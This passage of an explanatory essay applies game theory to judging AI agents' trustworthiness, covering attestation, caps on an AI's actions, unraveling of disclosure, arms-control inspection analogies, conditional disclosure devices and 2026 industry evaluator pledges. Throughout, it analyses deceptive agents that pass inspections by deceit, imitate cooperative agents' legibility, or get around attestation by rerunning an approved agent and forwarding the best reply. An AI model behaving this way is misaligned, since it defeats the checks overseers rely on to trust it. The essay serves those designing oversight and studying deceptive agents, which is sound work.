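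If the chip is sound and its maker has kept the keys safe, attestation proves that a particular program was running on a particular kind of machine. It doesn't prove that the program is honest, since the chip will also sign the fingerprint of a thief's program. It covers the instructions and tools only if the fingerprint includes them. It also doesn't stop the haulier from running the approved agent 50 times and forwarding the reply it likes best, or from bypassing the agent and phoning the driver. Attestation makes a false copy harder to produce, which raises $m$, but the detection rate still depends on the original inspection.

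### What to permit when doubt remains

Few inspections will establish an agent's type conclusively, so the observer also has to decide how much the agent may do. Bergemann and colleagues apply their model of capped actions to this choice. The human now knows the AI's capabilities but not its bias $b$, the amount by which it wants actions to be too high. The human's beliefs about $b$ have mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Bergemann and colleagues call a training process more interpretable if it leaves a smaller variance.

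They prove that when the possible biases are not too large, the human can do no better than a single cap on the AI's actions, set at

$$\bar a = 1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Bias and uncertainty about it are therefore interchangeable in setting the cap. The cap should be 0.6 when the bias is known to be 0.4, and also when the bias averages 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

Alignment and interpretability reinforce each other in their effect on the human's payoff. With a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the average bias from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a further small reduction in variance about 75% more valuable. This is because the human gives a better-aligned AI more freedom, and so gains more from knowing how the AI will use it.

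Interpretability can reduce the human's payoff when the average bias is high. By their formula, an AI with a known bias of 0.35 causes an expected loss of about 0.065. If its bias is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, the expected loss is about 0.062, because the cap limits the damage when the bias is 0.55 and the human benefits when it is 0.15.

This should not discourage the warehouse from inspecting. The comparison is between two training processes, one of which sometimes produces a much better AI. If the human could find out whether a given AI's bias was 0.15 or 0.55 and set the cap accordingly, the expected loss would fall to about 0.051. Learning more about an existing agent therefore helps an observer that can adjust its limits in response. The result also assumes that the designer can commit to its rules, which the warehouse may find hard.

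An observer that learns nothing about the agent can still limit how much it could lose. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that asks an AI which patients need a treatment. The AI is either aligned or trying to do harm, and the hospital cannot tell which. The hospital gains 1 from treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 from treating one who doesn't. It knows what share of patients need treatment, so it would notice a report that contradicted this figure. It protects itself mainly by choosing which patient attributes to show the AI.

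Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital shows the AI one attribute, which singles out 10% of all patients. An aligned AI may be able to show that everyone in that 10% needs treatment. A hostile AI can at most get the hospital to treat that 10% when none of them need it. It cannot get the other 90% treated, because the hospital would treat them only if at least half needed it, which would be 45% of all patients, and only 30% need treatment. The best outcome is a gain of 0.1 and the worst is a loss of 0.1. Both grow as the hospital singles out more patients, up to 30%.

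If 40% of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more opportunity to lie. When an attribute splits patients 40 to 60, the AI can persuade the hospital to treat the 60%, none of whom need it. The hospital can gain 0.4 at best and lose 0.6 at worst. If the hospital instead singles out just under 20% of patients, it limits both the possible gain and the possible loss to about 0.2.

The right choice depends on how much weight the hospital gives to the worst case. This weight could be its probability that the AI is hostile. In the 40% example, the hospital should accept the full exposure if the weight is below a third, and the smaller exposure if it is between a third and a half. Above a half, it should give the AI no new information, whatever share of patients need treatment.

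The cut-off of one half assumes that gains and losses are equal. The warehouse loses 15 from a bad partner and gains 5 from a good one, so by similar reasoning it would withhold trust once the chance of deception exceeds a quarter. A warehouse that could not afford even one large theft might prefer to limit each load rather than rely on the average outcome. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the AI is either perfectly aligned or as harmful as possible. This is too pessimistic for most hauliers, but the resulting limit holds even if an agent has passed every inspection by deceit.

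## Judging an agent that refuses inspection or has no choice

In the haulage game, the warehouse doesn't trust any closed agent, and each one gets a payoff of 0. A real warehouse will meet agents that refuse inspection and give a reason, and it must decide how much to hold the refusal against them. According to a well-known economic argument, refusing is close to a confession.

### How silence comes to mark the worst

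Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, study people who can prove what they know at no cost but cannot prove anything false. Suppose haulage agents keep anywhere from 0% to 100% of their bargains, with every rate equally common, and each can prove its true record at no cost. The warehouse pays more to agents it expects to be more reliable.

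If no agent shows its record, the warehouse treats each one as average, at 50%. Every agent above 50% then does better by showing its record. The rest average 25%, so those above 25% do better by showing theirs too. The average among those still withholding drops to 12.5%, then to about 6%, and so on, until only the very worst agents have nothing to gain by showing their records. Economists call this unraveling. If agents are either cooperative or deceptive, it takes a single step, because the cooperative ones prove that they are cooperative, so the rest must be deceptive.

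Inferring an agent's intent from its refusal to be inspected works only if a bad agent cannot produce a good record. Inspections of AI agents don't meet that condition, because some deceptive agents pass them and a cooperative agent can't fully prove its intent.

### What stops the unraveling

Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) added a cost of disclosure. Suppose that showing its record costs an agent as much as 15 percentage points of reliability are worth. At first, when silent agents are assumed to average 50%, only agents above 65% gain by showing their records. The silent average then falls to 32.5%, so agents above 47.5% gain by disclosing too. The cut-off keeps falling towards 30%, where the silent agents average 15% and an agent at 30% would gain exactly what disclosure costs it. An agent at 29% therefore stays silent, and the warehouse treats it as 15%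 reliable, about half its true reliability.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considered observers who don't know whether the sender could have disclosed anything. Suppose disclosure is free again, but one agent in five cannot show its record, however good it is, and the warehouse can't tell which agents those are. Let $x$ be the reliability below which agents that could disclose choose not to. An agent at the cut-off must be as reliable as the average silent agent:

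$$x = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8x \times x/2}{0.2 + 0.8x}, \qquad x \approx 0.31.$$

An agent that keeps 5% of its bargains can now stay silent and be judged as if it kept 31%. This hurts agents that keep 90% but cannot prove it, because they are judged at 31% too.

### What a refusal is worth

Both obstacles apply to AI agents. Suppose again that 70% of agents are cooperative, but that 30% of those cannot be legible. Suppose also that no deceptive agent accepts inspection. Of 1,000 agents, 210 cooperative ones and all 300 deceptive ones refuse, so the probability that a refusing agent is cooperative is

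$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3} \approx 0.41.$$

A warehouse that took refusal as proof of bad intent would be wrong about 210 of 510 agents. Still, only 41% of them are honest, well short of the 75% the warehouse needs before handing over a winter's worth of dock space. It could offer these agents a smaller job. If an honest partner still earns it 5, the job is worth offering as long as a dishonest partner can't cost it more than 3.5.

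The probability that a refusing agent is cooperative depends heavily on how many cooperative agents have to refuse. If 10% had to instead of 30%, the probability would be 0.19, and if 60% had to, it would be 0.58. The probability also depends on how often deceptive agents refuse. If they refused only 30% of the time, like the cooperative ones, a refusal would leave the warehouse's estimate unchanged at 0.70.

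The warehouse can often do better by finding out which agents were able to accept inspection. Suppose that 30% of deceptive agents also run on models that hide their reasoning, and that the warehouse can check which model an agent uses. Then 300 agents have an excuse, and 70% of them are cooperative, the same share as in the whole population. The other 210 agents that refuse are all deceptive. Once the warehouse sets aside the agents with an excuse, unraveling works on the rest.

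But a haulier chooses its model. If every deceptive haulier switched to a closed model, which hides its reasoning, all 300 deceptive agents would have the excuse and the warehouse would be back at 41%. The excuse is therefore more convincing if the haulier adopted the closed model before anyone asked for an inspection.

### Testing an innocent reason

A cooperative agent may refuse inspection because legibility costs it too much. In the first example, it expects to lose 2.6 by becoming legible at $k=12$, so the warehouse could offer to pay 2.6 towards the cost. This offer wouldn't attract deceptive agents if the inspection catches half of them, because they would expect to lose 2.5 even if legibility were free. If an agent still refuses after the warehouse offers to pay the full cost, cost cannot be the reason.

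The agent may also refuse inspection to protect its principal, the person or firm it acts for. In the simulated company that Taraz and colleagues studied, opening the agents' reasoning would have exposed an employee's account of harassment, and an agent that refuses in such a case is doing its job. The warehouse could propose that an outside inspector read the reasoning and report only whether it contains a plan to break the bargain.

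If the developer forbids disclosure, every agent running on that model will refuse, so the warehouse can't learn anything about this agent from its refusal. The warehouse can check the developer's policy and ask for something the haulier controls, such as a log of the agent's actions or a deposit.

An agent is hardest to judge when it refuses inspection because the observer or a rival could exploit what the inspection reveals. Sometimes the information that would reassure the observer would also endanger the agent.

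### When inspection endangers the inspected

States run into this problem when they negotiate over weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state too large a military advantage. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

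In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms and another tries to detect it. An agreement without inspections can hold if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda G - a.$$

The right-hand side is the arming state's expected gain from cheating. The state pays $a$ for a round of investment, which produces a new weapon with probability $\lambda$, and the weapon makes the state better off by $G$ than it would be if the agreement collapsed. The left-hand side is its expected loss. $S$ is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other state's spies detect the investment before it succeeds. The factor $\delta$ discounts later payoffs.

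With the invented values $\delta=0.99$, $\lambda=0.1$, $G=60$, $a=1$ and $S=10$, the spies have to detect about 44% of investments. If they detect only 20%, the agreement needs inspectors. But inspectors may learn so much that their own state would do better to break the agreement and attack. When every level of openness is either too low to deter cheating or too high to be safe, the two states cannot reach an agreement, although both would save money by having one.

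After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only the largest warships, which other countries could count through espionage.

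In this account, a state's intentions hardly matter, because enough monitoring would deter even an aggressive state from cheating. A peaceful state and an aggressive one can refuse the same inspection for the same reason. An observer should likewise be cautious about inferring bad intent when an agent refuses to hand over its weights. Anyone with a copy can search at leisure for messages that make the agent concede, and the haulier cannot remove such a weakness without retraining the agent.

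The comparison is weaker when the agent has only money to lose. If the warehouse learns the highest price the haulier would pay, the haulier gets a worse deal but stays in business. The haulier can count that loss as part of $k$, and the warehouse can compensate the haulier for it. Software also allows inspections that no human could carry out. A person who tours a base remembers the layout, but the warehouse could use a program that reads everything and reports only yes or no, and then delete it.

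Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm and costs very little to run compared with arms or war. These simplifications fit agents poorly. False alarms are a concern for an agent, and so is cost, especially if the agent would have to run on a sparse model that needs a hundred times as much computing.

### Opening up only to a partner that cannot exploit it

An agent in this position could disclose its information only to partners that have bound themselves not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows what this can achieve with an example of two countries close to war, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar.

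In this example, which uses invented numbers, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and they fight if Country 2 rejects the offer. War does 0.1 of damage to each country. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it will accept as little as 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 puts the chance of a strong army at 30%, and its best offer is 0.2. If Country 2 is strong, it rejects this offer and fights. Country 2 then expects 0.6 and Country 1 expects 0.2, so the war wastes the other 0.2.

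A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. If it knew the place, it would attack, and Country 2 would lose 0.2 of the 0.6 it gets from the settlement. Since that would leave only 0.4, the strong Country 2 prefers to refuse inspection and fight, even though inspection would prove its strength.

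DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), helps explain why unraveling fails here. It cites a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full disclosure if there is no circle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. A country with a weak army would like to pass for one with a strong army, but not the reverse, so army strength alone creates no circle. However, a country with its weak point in the north and one with its weak point in the south would each like to pass for the other, which creates a circle. If a strong Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would do so, and unraveling would work as usual.

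Suppose Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.7 and not to attack the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 and Country 1 gets 0.3, so each is 0.1 better off than in a war.

The main theorem extends this to any number of players with private information. Each player submits a "device", a binding rule that reads the other players' devices and then decides whom to tell its private information and how to act. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, which means that some joint plan produces it, where the plan can depend on everybody's private information and on a shared random signal. And for each player $j$ and each type $t_j$ that the player might be, the expected payoff $x_j(t_j)$ must satisfy

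$$x_j(t_j) \ge \max_{a_j}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the highest payoff the player could expect if all the others joined in the harshest plan against it, $\tau_{-j}$, and withheld their private information from it. Here $u_j$ is the player's payoff, which depends on all players' types $t$ and actions, and $a_j$ is the action it chooses in response.

To support such an outcome, each device checks that the others are the expected ones, discloses its player's information to them, and carries out the joint plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices share information only with each other and carry out the harshest plan. That player then gets at most the right-hand side of the inequality, so it has no reason to deviate.

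The assumptions are demanding. Players cannot disclose anything false, and each can reveal either its exact type or nothing. They start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. They can read one another's devices, and they cannot back out of a device after submitting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system is this transparent and this able to commit itself.

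They also construct a version for program equilibrium, in which each program checks how the others would behave instead of requiring them to be exact copies of itself. To keep the programs from checking one another forever, each cooperates without further checks with a small probability $\epsilon$. This makes them slightly exploitable, but a deviating player can gain at most $(1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when $\epsilon$ is 1%.

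A partner who reads an agent's code may learn its secrets before agreeing to any condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only their devices' outputs. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device withheld, the environment deletes everything inside it. Agents from different developers may still be unable to understand each other's commitments, especially if these are encoded in neural network weights.

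A warehouse can use a simpler form of the same idea to find out why an agent refuses inspection. Suppose that 150 of the 210 cooperative agents that refuse are afraid the warehouse will exploit their price limits, and that they accept inspection once it binds itself to use a sealed one. The 300 deceptive agents still refuse, because a promise not to exploit their prices doesn't protect them from being exposed as cheats. That leaves 60 cooperative agents among the 360 that refuse, so an agent that refuses now has only a 17% chance of being cooperative.

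This works only if the warehouse can keep its side of the arrangement. If a deceptive agent knows that the warehouse cannot bind itself, it can safely offer to open up to inspection on the condition that the warehouse does so, and the offer is then not evidence of cooperative intent.

### Whether more transparency is always better

Some researchers who work on cooperation between AI systems are unsure whether a small increase in transparency would make cooperation more likely overall, though they accept that some efficient outcomes are impossible without transparency.

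The two-country example supports this caution. If a third party forced a strong Country 2 to admit inspectors but did nothing to restrain Country 1, Country 2 would get 0.4 instead of 0.6. Transparency helped both countries only when Country 1 could also commit itself.

Even with both abilities, the theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible. Any settlement that gives a strong Country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both countries as war. If Country 1's device accepts only 0.62 and Country 2's accepts only 0.78, the countries will fight even though each can read the other's device perfectly. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that agents will need to either coordinate on a target outcome or be flexible about which one they accept.

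An observer should therefore not prefer an agent just because it discloses more. If the haulier's agent reveals its plans for the load but not its price limit, it is withholding information that the warehouse doesn't need and could exploit.

### When every agent accepts

Agents with different intentions can also all choose openness, an outcome called pooling, while each is still free to refuse. The first haulier to open its agent's reasoning to inspection may have had unusually good intentions, but once customers expect this, other hauliers will do the same whatever their intentions.

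In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies promised to accept outside evaluation. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed his company, Anthropic, to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's to check whether it follows its safety practices and to report incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a White House document promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Once these companies had all made such a promise, it did little to distinguish one from another.

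The terms of access were potentially more informative. In November, OpenAI named four assessors, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for giving them less access than Altman had promised. But restrictive terms can have innocent reasons. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or hiding risks.

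### When a rule requires it

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that legislation on advanced AI include embedded evaluators. If a law similarly required every haulage agent to open its reasoning to inspection, an agent's compliance would not be evidence of its intent, but what the inspection found still would be.

If 70% of agents are cooperative and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a pass justifies trust as long as the inspection catches at least 24% of deceptive agents. But a compulsory inspection may benefit the warehouse less than a voluntary one of the same quality. If the inspection catches half of the deceptive agents ($d=0.5$), 686 cooperative agents and 150 deceptive ones pass out of 1,000. The warehouse gains 1,180 by trusting all of them, compared with 3,430 when inspection is voluntary and the deceptive agents stay away.

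That comparison assumes that deceptive agents cannot avoid the inspection. If the law applies only to agents that want to trade, a deceptive agent can still leave the market, and at $d=0.5$ it would, because it would expect to lose 5.5 by staying. Agents then choose whether to trade rather than whether to be open, and entering the market is evidence of intent. But cooperative agents that cannot be legible would have to leave as well.

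A law that requires disclosure also makes refusal easier to interpret, because once every haulier has had time to adopt a model that can be inspected, few can claim they are unable to comply. However, an agent under such a law can no longer choose to disclose only to partners that won't exploit it, so the same law should restrict what inspectors may do with the information.

An agent can still choose to be more legible than the law requires, but it may have to go further to set itself apart. In the version of the haulage game where agents choose their level of legibility $l$, a deceptive agent that earns trust whenever it passes expects $15 - 41l$, so without a legal minimum it stops imitating at $l \approx 0.37$. Suppose that a law requires every agent to be at $l=0.2$ or above and that no agent can leave the market. A deceptive agent that does only the minimum and earns no trust gives up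 1.2 in capability and expects to lose another 4 from flags. Its alternative to imitation is now a loss of 5.2, so it will keep imitating until

$$15 - 41l = -5.2, \qquad l \approx 0.49.$$

Going that far would still be worthwhile for cooperative agents, since they would expect about 6.4 if the warehouse trusted them. But if the warehouse kept using the old threshold of 0.37, it would attract imitators that had previously stayed away.
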